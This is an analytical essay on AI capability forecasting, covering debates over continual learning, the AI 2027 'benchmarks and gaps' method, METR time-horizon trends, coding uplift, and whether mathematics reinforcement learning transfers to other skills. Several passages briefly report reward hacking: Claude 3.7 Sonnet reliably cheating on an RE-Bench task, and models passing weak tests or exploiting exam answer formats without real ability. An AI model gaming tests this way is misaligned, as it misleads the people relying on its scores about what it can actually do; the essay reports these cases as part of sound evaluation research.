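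In a reply posted under Patel's essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed that learning is the main obstacle, writing that for most useful tasks something else usually stops AI systems first. At the time, they could not match people given three hours for a software task, which he attributed to the systems being poor agents or simply confused. A person learns little on the job in three hours, so a lack of such learning can't explain much of the difference. Greenblatt also thought that simple fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would probably fix Patel's podcasting problems and that companies just hadn't made this easy to use, which would make part of the gap a missing product feature.

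Greenblatt sees the remaining difference between people and machines as one of degree. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples to learn from, but both weaknesses are shrinking. By his rough calculation, a human lifetime uses perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, or more than 3,000 lifetimes. If the weaknesses disappeared and a system learned as much from each operation as the best people do, it would therefore be far beyond human level almost at once. Greenblatt expects AI research to be fully automated before that happens.

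Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 forecast, disagreed with Patel mainly about the date, and gave even odds that AI would have on-the-job learning by the end of 2028. He expects AI systems to become superhuman programmers first and then speed up research, so an advance that would otherwise come in 2032 would arrive years earlier. Patel thinks AI needs on-the-job learning before it can replace most workers, while Kokotajlo's argument requires only that AI can replace programmers and AI researchers without it.

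### Forgetting, and building on earlier lessons

The difficulty of continual learning depends partly on which problem people mean by it. Lampinen argues that much of the field spent years on the wrong one, catastrophic forgetting. A neural network trained on one task and then another often loses its ability to do the first, because the same weights serve both tasks. One remedy, replay, mixes old examples in with the new. Another protects the weights that matter most to earlier tasks.

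Lampinen thinks scale has greatly reduced this problem without removing it. Older experiments used small networks, and in larger ones new learning interferes less with earlier learning. Pretraining on a broad range of data also helps. Developers train language models in several stages on very different material, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. A network that seems to have forgotten a task can sometimes still hold the information internally and recover the task after brief retraining of its final layers. Lampinen also argues that standard techniques substantially reduce loss of plasticity, in which early training leaves a network less able to learn later.

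Transformer is more pessimistic, saying that catastrophic forgetting is no less inevitable in modern models and that larger ones may forget more. The two accounts may rely on different measures of forgetting. A large model can lose a smaller share of its knowledge than a small one and still lose more facts, because it had more to begin with. Lampinen's point about staged training shows that developers can manage forgetting when they control the data and its order, but not that a model could safely learn from whatever its users say.

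Lampinen thinks the larger remaining problem is building on earlier lessons. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts finds the next one easier, and learning it may deepen her understanding of the old ones. Language models can often learn a new task from examples in their context, but developers have only partial methods, and no general one, for carrying what the models learned into later work. A model can write notes, retrieve documents or generate practice material from what it has read. Developers can also train it to act without certain instructions as it did with them, so that the lesson moves from the context into the weights.

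Combining these methods may be enough, in which case the main obstacle would be the cost of updating a large model separately for each user. Otherwise, researchers may have to remove the sharp boundary between a model's context and its weights. The brain has no such boundary and forms memories over every timescale from milliseconds to years.

This distinction helps in judging claims of a breakthrough. In November 2025 Google published Nested Learning, a design in which some layers of a network update quickly and others slowly. Its test model, HOPE, beat standard models on several benchmarks. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the design was probably just making the model "forget a little bit less". The tests didn't measure whether HOPE could acquire new skills in real settings, and the model had at most 1.3 billion parameters, a tiny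 fraction of what leading models are thought to have. HOPE is therefore evidence of progress on the older problem of forgetting, but little evidence of progress on learning new skills in real settings, which would matter most to an employer.

### A survey with little agreement

An informal survey of AI safety researchers shows that the question is unsettled. Ten people replied, including staff at METR and Redwood Research and several graduate students. One asked the organisers not to publish their own answers. The organisers were writing a series of essays on continual learning and wanted both forecasts and reactions to their arguments. They defined an effective continual learner as an agent that keeps updating during deployment and learns new abilities efficiently from the updates without catastrophically forgetting old ones.

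On 15 of the 18 numerical questions, some respondents answered above the midpoint and others below it. Answers to each of the three forecasting questions spanned 70 percentage points. Five of seven respondents gave less than a 50% chance that such agents would be widespread within three years, and three of those gave less than 30%. Yet four of six gave more than a 50% chance that the first transformative AI systems would be continual learners. The organisers counted a system as transformative if it could do the work of most full-time jobs or work that earns over half of the world's wages.

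Some of the spread came from the wording. One respondent who gave 40% for widespread agents would have given about 65% for working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security. Two commenters objected that the definition seemed to exclude models that write down skills for themselves. Nine people chosen this way can't represent the field, but their answers show that researchers who have thought about the subject make different forecasts.

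None of the forecasts directly measures whether continual learning is the bottleneck. The first transformative systems could be continual learners because systems without that ability would not be transformative, or because developers added it to systems that would have been transformative anyway.

### Whether the gap is binding

Use of AI systems and the revenue of the companies that sell them grew steeply in 2025 and 2026, while the models' weights stayed fixed between releases. The lack of continual learning didn't prevent those gains. Lampinen similarly says that continual learning is not obviously necessary for any particular goal. But use and revenue might have grown much faster if the models had been able to learn continually.

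The length of a job makes a large difference. Take an invented case in which an AI assistant gets 70% of its tasks right every week, while a new employee starts at 50% and makes 10% fewer errors each week than the week before. The employee's success rate after n weeks is

1 − 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ

The assistant does better for the first four weeks, so it is the better choice for a month's work. The employee overtakes it after five weeks, and after 26 weeks gets about 97% right. Even if the developer has released a new model by then that makes a third fewer errors, the assistant reaches only 80%. A benchmark that tests both on the first day would favour the assistant, because it would not measure the improvement that makes the employee worth hiring.

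The example assumes that the assistant doesn't improve at all between releases, which memory files have made less realistic. In February 2026 the AI policy writer Dean Ball reported that the coding model Opus 4.6 searched his earlier projects for similar problems. For example, it found that a dataset had needed an unusual preparation step two months before, and planned for it. Ball came to think that existing methods could overcome more of the deficit than he had realised. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who replied to Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks that even if models stayed at roughly their current level without continual learning, they would still transform the world.

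Software suits these workarounds unusually well because code and its history are already text, as Patel acknowledged in June 2025. An editor's sense of timing or a manager's knowledge of whom to call is harder to put in a file. The gap is therefore probably a partial bottleneck in software and a more serious one in jobs that depend on unwritten knowledge, although Ball's and Patel's reports are each one user's impressions.

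Greenblatt's objection has also weakened somewhat since 2025. He was right that a system that can't finish a three-hour task has a more urgent problem than being unable to learn over six months. But as systems complete longer tasks, the inability to learn becomes more likely to be their next bottleneck. Patel could therefore be right about a later bottleneck even if he was wrong about the main one in 2025.

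### What would settle the dispute

Ordinary benchmarks can't settle the dispute over continual learning because they test a system only once. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should track how a system changes as it gains experience, and note that existing tests for problems that arise during this process cover only narrow domains. Memory benchmarks such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval, which AISI mentions, test how well a model uses long conversations. Like most of the memory tests given to GPT-5, they don't measure whether a system gets better at its work.

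*The Novelty Bottleneck* gives a more precise criterion. It assumes that a fraction ν of the decisions in a task are new to the AI agent and need human input. If ν stays constant, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. If the agent learns as it works, ν falls. Under the paper's own test, its claim would be refuted if ν(t) shrank in proportion to t^(−α), with α > 0, within a single task. According to the paper, no system had shown this as of March 2026.

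That condition is too easy to meet if the aim is to replace people. The totals below count the decisions that need human input, with a starting share of 20%.

| Rate of learning α | Human decisions in a task with 1,000 decisions | In a task with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no learning) | 200 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 111 | 885 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 40 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

The size of the learning rate α matters much more than whether it is above zero. An agent with α = 0.1 is learning, but a task ten times as large still needs about eight times as much human effort. Effort grows with the logarithm of the task's size, the outcome the paper associates with agents that learn, only at α = 1.

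A direct experiment would put the same AI model to work for several firms over six months, on tasks that arrive in random order of difficulty. In one group the system would keep its notes and any updates, and in another the researchers would wipe them after each session. New human employees would do comparable work. The researchers would record how much of the work was usable without correction. They would repeat old tasks to detect forgetting and include related but unfamiliar ones to detect transfer. A third group would get a stronger model with no lasting memory, so that the researchers could compare the benefit of memory with that of another possible improvement.

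If Patel is right, the system whose memory is wiped would start near the employees and fall steadily behind them, and letting it keep its memory would close only a small part of the gap. If notes are enough, as Mowshowitz expects, the system that kept them would improve about as fast as the employees. If the AI was already far behind in the first week, or if the stronger model without memory gained more than the weaker model with memory, something other than continual learning would be the bottleneck in those jobs.

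## Adding up the gaps in the AI 2027 forecast

A list of missing abilities like the AI Security Institute's doesn't show how long they will take to develop. In April 2025 a group of forecasters tried to use such a list to estimate when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", the system that sets off a rapid acceleration of research in the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) called their main method "benchmarks and gaps" in *Timelines Forecast*. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, applied the same method with its own numbers.

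AI 2027 defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do every coding task involved in AI research. An AI company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers, and each copy would finish tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition doesn't include deciding which research to do.

Lifland and Jurkovic also tried a simpler method, which extended the trend in time horizons until they were long enough for a superhuman coder. But the horizon had to be long enough to make up for everything the test tasks left out, and Lifland's guess was 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. He gave more weight to benchmarks and gaps, which has five steps:

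1. Forecast when AI systems will saturate RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks.
2. List what a system at that level would still lack.
3. Estimate how many months it would take to close each gap at the 2024 rate of AI progress.
4. Add up the months.
5. Adjust the total for AI speeding up AI research.

### The starting point

METR's RE-Bench contains tasks such as making code run faster or fine-tuning a small language model. Each task has an automatic score that people and AI systems can check as they work. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, dropping one because a model could do well on it by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it.

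The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI score in April 2025 was about 0.6, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved by making several attempts and keeping the best one. Lifland and Jurkovic set saturation at 1.5, which would beat about 95% of human attempts. They thought this was close to the best person's average.

AI 2027 fitted an S-shaped curve to past record scores, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026. Nobody knew the highest possible score, so the curve's ceiling of around 2.0 was an assumption. Moving this ceiling by 0.25 shifted the date by about half a year. Jurkovic's 80% range for saturation ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031.

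### The seven gaps

AI 2027 predicted that a system at that level would sometimes do hours-long tasks almost alone, but would need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks. Real projects often involve far more code than RE-Bench tasks and lack the score those tasks come with. The table gives the median estimate for each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

| Gap | What the system must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
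|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Coding projects that take people about a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | The same, in files totalling over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | The same, with a vague description and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | The same, across several codebases that work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
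| Specialization | The same, on the actual projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | The same, with 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The time-horizon estimate rests on the most data. Lifland expected a system that had just saturated RE-Bench to complete tasks of about 2.7 hours with 80% reliability, and the middle of his range for the milestone was tasks of about 89 hours. Going from 2.7 to 89 hours takes about five doublings, or 15 months at three months each. His simulation, which also allowed for the trend speeding up or slowing down, gave 18 months.

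The other estimates involve more guesswork. For engineering complexity, Lifland treated the larger codebase as two more doublings, or six months, then halved this to three months because nothing else about the task was getting harder. For feedback loops, Jurkovic measured how far models lagged on "messier" tasks. Among tasks longer than an hour, the best success rate on the messier ones was about 10%, reached by OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. GPT-4o had passed that rate on the tidier ones in May 2024, seven months earlier. On shorter tasks, the lag was 15 months.

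Jurkovic's median for this gap was still only three months, partly because of how the method calculates medians. Each forecaster gave an 80% range, and the median for every gap except time horizon was the geometric mean of the range's two ends. A forecaster who lowers only the best-case estimate therefore also lowers the median. If the upper end is 18 months, cutting the lower end from 2 months to 0.5 reduces the median from 6 months to 3.

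### What the totals mean

Adding the median times for individual gaps does not necessarily give the median total time. Suppose two gaps are each equally likely to take 1, 6 or 36 months. Each has a median of 6, so the medians add up to 12. If the gaps are independent, the nine equally likely totals are 2, 7, 7, 12, 37, 37, 42, 42 and 72. Their median is 37, because a long delay in either gap is enough to make the total long. If the two gaps always take the same time as each other, the possible totals are 2, 12 and 72, and the median is 12.

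Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a correlation of 0.7 between gaps, so their case falls between these two. A rough calculation from Lifland's ranges gives a median total of a little over 50 months, compared with 42.5 in the table. The averages are higher still. For example, his range for feedback loops, 0.8 to 45 months, has a median of 6 months but an average of about 21.

The size of each gap also depends on its place in the list. Each milestone keeps the requirements of the one before it and adds another, so no system can reach a later one first. The forecasters can therefore add the months without counting the same progress twice, but each estimate covers only the progress that remains after the earlier gaps. Lifland gave parallel projects just 1.4 months because he thought a system that could handle huge codebases would already have most of the necessary skills. If feedback loops came first,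 their estimate would probably be longer and the time-horizon estimate shorter, so the largest number in the table doesn't identify the bottleneck.

The last line covers gaps that nobody had thought of. It makes up 13% of Lifland's total, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. No data could support these figures, and the ranges are wide. At the upper end of Lifland's range, unknown gaps would take 30 months, which would raise his total from 42.5 to 67 months.

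### AI that speeds up the work

The totals are based on AI progress continuing at its 2024 rate, but better AI systems should speed up AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that algorithmic progress, which they counted as half of all AI progress, would be 5% to 60% faster once systems saturated RE-Bench. By the time a superhuman coder arrived, Lifland expected algorithmic progress to be 8.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and Jurkovic expected 5.5 times. The simulation raised the speed gradually between those points. It also slowed the growth of computing power from 2029 and subtracted a few months because companies have better models internally than they release.

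The resulting median dates were December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After allowing for factors outside the model, the forecasters moved these dates to 2030, 2028 and 2033.

In May 2025 Lifland revised the model, mostly to take better account of diminishing returns to research, and his median date moved 15 months later, to March 2030. In December the forecasters disclosed an error in the code. They had meant to interpolate the extra speed, which is the multiplier minus one, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. If research runs at 1.1 times its normal speed at the start and 8.5 times at the end, the speed halfway through should be

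1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The code instead gave √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06. The error made the median date about nine months too early, a larger effect than most of the gaps in the table. They also found a mistake in Lifland's reasoning about cost and speed. With that mistake corrected, his reasoning would have given about 9 months on one set of data and 22 on another, instead of the 6.9 he had written.

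### The case for a longer path

Critics objected that people have poor intuitions about which abilities a job requires, so new gaps tend to appear once the old ones close. Lifland replied that earlier benchmarks were usually more obviously far from what general intelligence or superhuman coding would take, but he accepted the historical warning, since people once thought chess would require general intelligence. The line for other gaps partly answers the objection, but only if the unknown gaps are about as large as he guessed. Critics also pointed out that the list omitted the ability to come up with new ideas. Lifland thought superhuman coding hardly needed this ability and that AI already had it to some extent.

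FutureSearch accepted the method but expected progress to take much longer, although its time-horizon estimate was the shortest of the three. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch called feedback loops the biggest point of disagreement. Developers train systems on human ratings or automatic tests, and he argued that if a project takes people six months, producing training examples or checking the results may take about as long. In RE-Bench experiments, AI agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, so losing access to the score would probably reduce the agents' performance more. Schwarz's argument is less convincing for projects that people have already finished, because the code and history are available as training data, and checking a finished program is often quicker than writing it.

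On engineering complexity, Schwarz doubted that a trend from small codebases would hold for changes of 20,000 lines. He expected the cost of running models to fall about tenfold a year, a much slower decline than the other forecasters expected. He thought the most likely unforeseen gap was communication between agents, such as agreeing who does which part of a project and how to combine the results. In October 2025, FutureSearch (2025) restated its view that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures forecasters had predicted.

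Another objection, based on Amdahl's law, is that faster coding leaves researchers waiting for experiments to finish. The forecast already allows for some of this, since Lifland estimates that coders working 30 times as fast speed up algorithmic progress only 8.5 times. By Amdahl's formula, this would mean that coding takes 91% of the researchers' time. If coding takes half their time, the overall speed-up is less than two. Having many more coders could raise the speed-up, for instance if they found ways to run experiments with less computing power. The objection affects only the last step of the method, but that step shortens the forecast considerably.

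There is still little evidence on this point. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research in 2026 and saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously slow progress over the next twelve months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But METR changed its mind about these obstacles several times during the study and said it had no confidence in the conclusion.

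### The case against extrapolating

These objections would all make the forecast later. But in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, which the research institute Epoch AI published a month before the AI 2027 forecast, Erdil (2025) argued that forecasts based on present abilities tend to be too slow. He thought extrapolation worked fairly well for tasks that AI could already do to some minimal standard, but badly for tasks it couldn't do at all.

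His evidence was a series of past mistakes. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could specify as rules. After 2012, the most successful systems made predictions from labelled data, and many people expected future AI to be a better prediction machine. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. Erdil made a similar objection to the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by less than 1% in ten years. He considered the estimate reasonable for slightly better language models, but not for systems with new abilities.

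For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil recommended starting from the human brain, which shows that a solution exists. He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ in total by age 30. Computers could already match both figures, and for most tasks developers had as much data as a person encounters in a lifetime, so he concluded that AI needed a better learning algorithm.

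To estimate when someone would find one, he used the computing power spent on the search. He assumed the search would take at most 10⁴⁵ operations, his upper limit for evolution. Researchers had probably used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰, and he expected that to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which is three tenfold increases out of the 15 to 19 remaining. If each is equally likely to bring success, the chance by 2030 is 16% to 20%. He rounded this to 20% and halved it to 10% for uncertainty about the model, but thought the true figure was significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

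The 20% depends almost entirely on the assumption that each tenfold increase is equally likely to succeed, which has little evidence behind it. Erdil's historical examples are also all cases where people expected too little. They leave out cases like Dostert's forecast for machine translation, which committed the first-step fallacy and was too optimistic. Erdil's argument still exposes a weakness in adding up gaps. The forecasters gave every gap its own stretch of time, using distributions that never allow a gap to take zero time. But a new training method could close several gaps at once, much as learning from ordinary text gave translation systems both vocabulary and knowledge of the world.

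### Time horizons since the forecast

No AI system appears to have a published RE-Bench score of 1.5 or higher, so the first step of the forecast remains hard to grade. Time horizons give more evidence on the first gap. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

On METR's January 2026 version of the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of one hour and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of more than five hours. Later that year, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January release, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. Lifland and Jurkovic's median assumption had been 4.5 months, so on this measure progress was faster than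 they expected.

METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was then using. To estimate a 50% horizon, researchers need enough tasks longer than the horizon as well as enough shorter ones. When a system can do most of the longest tasks, the test is close to saturation, and the estimated horizon depends on a handful of results and the shape of the curve researchers fit to them.

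In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Jurkovic contributed to the update, which was based on evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

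AI time horizons also depend on how reliable the work must be and how easy it is to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026, AI systems would have a 50% horizon of years or even decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argued that data on work inside OpenAI and Google showed much shorter horizons than METR's tests. At 80% reliability, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the AI 2027 scenario had implied. Such data depend partly on which tasks employees choose to give to AI, but they cover the messy work that benchmarks tend to leave out.

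Together, these results support FutureSearch's view of which gap would be hard to close. Systems improved quickly on long tasks with clear tests, but less on work that is hard to check. The results don't show whether closing the gap will take the 18 months FutureSearch estimated, because no benchmark directly measures the feedback-loop milestone.

### From seven gaps to one measure of usefulness

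At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both of its earlier methods with the AI Futures Model. Its coding milestone was the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. The forecasters used METR's time horizons to estimate how much more progress was needed to reach that milestone, instead of adding up seven gaps. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the group at the time called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

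By August the forecasters had lost some of their confidence in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes the software engineers at AI companies. If U is today's uplift and the extra speed, U − 1, doubles every d months, uplift after t months is

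1 + (U − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take about 21 months, until May 2028. This date depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Estimates ranged from 1.04 in a METR study, which METR thought was too low, to 4 in a survey of Anthropic's employees. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the automated coder by about a year.

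Measuring uplift is better than listing gaps in one respect, which is that forecasters don't have to know which abilities are missing. Any weakness that users can't work around lowers the uplift, whether or not anyone has named it. For the same reason, uplift can't show which weakness is the bottleneck or whether a different one is about to replace it. Halstead himself raised the possibility of such a change, suggesting that technical skill might improve faster than a system's judgement about what is true and its tendency to do what people intended. The uplift trend would then slow.

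Lifland wrote in August that 2030, his adjusted forecast from 2025 for a superhuman coder, now looked better than the original model's date of December 2028. Three months later the group changed its mind again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%.

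They now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This is a broader milestone than the superhuman coder, because a company would prefer such systems alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The median was February 2027 among the runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure, and later when they also required a plausible figure for May 2026. They examined several explanations for their model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

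The new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, which ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace and is based on well-defined tasks. Anthropic also withheld the most important evidence from publication, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agreed that the dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

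## Training on mathematics and code: does the gain carry over?

The 2026 results on time horizons showed faster progress on coding than on work that is hard to check. One likely cause is a training method that needs problems whose answers a computer can check, and most such problems are in mathematics and programming. Most jobs consist largely of other work, so a jump in mathematics scores indicates general progress only if the training also improves performance on that other work.

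### Learning from checked answers

Developers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one, for instance by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running code against tests. A correct attempt usually earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Training then makes the model more likely to write attempts like the successful ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists formal proofs, games and factual questions with answers in a database as suitable tasks.

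A common version gives attempt i the score

A_i = (r_i − m) / s

where r_i is its reward, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at that problem. If two of eight attempts are correct, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing. The problems therefore have to be ones that the model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't.

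A model trained on mathematics can earn its rewards without cheating and still improve at nothing else. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, the model may learn to check its steps and abandon a bad approach, which would help with many kinds of work. But it may instead learn that answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, which helps only on that exam. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats cheating as the method's only failure mode, where a model writes a program that passes weak tests without really working.

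The main alternative is imitation, known as supervised fine-tuning. Developers train the model to predict each next word of worked solutions, usually written by a stronger model. The model is then trained on another model's reasoning instead of its own.

### The general factor in benchmark scores

The cheapest evidence about transfer comes from existing benchmark scores. If the models that are best at mathematics are also best at reading and coding, a single ability may lie behind all three. Factor analysis, the method behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, makes this idea precise. Researchers first rescale the scores so that every test has the same average and spread. In the simplest version, model i's score on test j is then

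x_ij = λ_j × g_i + e_ij

Here g_i is model i's level on the general factor that all the tests share, λ_j (the loading) is how strongly test j depends on that factor, and e_ij is everything else that affects the score. If the e_ij terms are uncorrelated across tests, the correlation between tests j and k is λ_j × λ_k, and the factor explains a fraction λ_j² of the variation on test j.

Researchers calculate the loadings from the correlations. Suppose tests A and B correlate at 0.72, A and C at 0.63, and B and C at 0.56. Then λ_A² = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so A's loading is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C. The factor explains 81%, 64% and 49% of the variation on the three tests, or about 65% on average.

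*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, analysed the scores of 29 models, many of them versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors described the scores best: comprehension (33% of the variation), next-word prediction (31%) and reasoning (17%). The sample was small and the statistical model fitted poorly, so the exact division is uncertain.

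*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a stronger general factor in a much larger sample of 591 models, which were compared on 12 tests. The published version uses scores from March 2024. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 among people taking intelligence tests. The general factor explained 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath it but found only one, which combined reading with knowledge. Some of the general factor's strength probably came from the choice of tests. All 12 used text, and the three knowledge tests were so alike that they correlated at 0.98 or more.

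Epoch AI's 2025 *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covered newer models and a wider range of benchmarks, drawn from the 39 behind its capabilities index. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The first component captured about half of that variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. This figure isn't directly comparable with Ilić and Gignac's 66%, because the methods and tests differ.

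Epoch also found a second component, which it called "borderline significant", but it did not state how much of the variation this component explained. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and acting as agents but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". This pattern of strengths and weaknesses matches what Anthropic appeared to be working on at the time.

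Epoch described two situations that could produce a large first component. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's effort on coding agents didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch thought the heavy spending on specialised training data was stronger evidence, though developers might spend the money even if training transferred well.

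### Why correlations can't settle it

Suppose a small, a medium and a large model score 30, 50 and 70 in mathematics and 40, 55 and 70 in writing. This perfect correlation fits two explanations equally well, but they predict different results if a developer trains the medium model on mathematics until it scores 70. If one ability governs both subjects, the model's writing score should also rise to 70. If larger models are better at writing only because they learned from more text of every kind, it should stay at 55.

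Real models differ in this way. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Parameter count therefore accounts for about 29% of the variation in that factor. Some of the rest probably comes from better data and training methods, which also tend to raise many scores together. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart also differ on almost any task, which helps explain why scores are highly correlated even between benchmarks on which current models diverge.

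Some of the correlations are also based on few models. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both, and required at least five models in common. With only five, two unrelated benchmarks would show a rank correlation of 0.9 or more by chance in about one of every 24 comparisons.

The correlations show that a model's score on one benchmark helps predict its score on another, so they are useful to a forecaster who expects developers to keep improving all abilities together. But someone has to train a model on one ability and test the others to learn how improving that ability affects the rest.

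### Mathematics training in a single model

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (July 2025), Huan, Li and colleagues first examined more than 20 publicly available models. They found that models trained by imitation often lost ability outside reasoning, while those trained by reinforcement learning usually didn't. But the models also had different starting points and training data, so the researchers then ran a controlled experiment.

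The researchers started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy of the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer. They trained another to imitate solutions written by a larger Qwen model, after removing the solutions with wrong answers. They then evaluated both copies on three groups of four tests each.

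| Average score | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other reasoning without ACPBench | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper reports an average of 60.0 for reinforcement on other reasoning, but the four underlying scores average 51.0. The third row leaves out ACPBench, a multiple-choice planning test on which the original model scored 10.7 and both trained copies scored above 65. Without ACPBench, imitation brought almost no gain on other reasoning. Reinforcement still raised the average by nearly ten points, and the score on one coding test rose from 29.7 to 40.6.

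Huan and colleagues also compared how far each kind of training had moved the model from its original behaviour. They asked each copy for a resignation email. In the reinforcement copy's reply, 14 words or word fragments had changed rank among the original model's preferred choices. In the imitation copy's reply, 158 had, including many like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long calculation. This suggests that imitation did more damage because it pulls the model towards another model's style, even where that style is useless, while reinforcement adjusts the model's own attempts.

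However, the reinforcement copy also got more practice. A rough calculation from the reported settings suggests that it made about 1.1 million attempts, while the imitation copy read worked solutions about 70,000 times. The advantage could therefore have come from the amount of practice as well as the kind.

### Which subjects benefit

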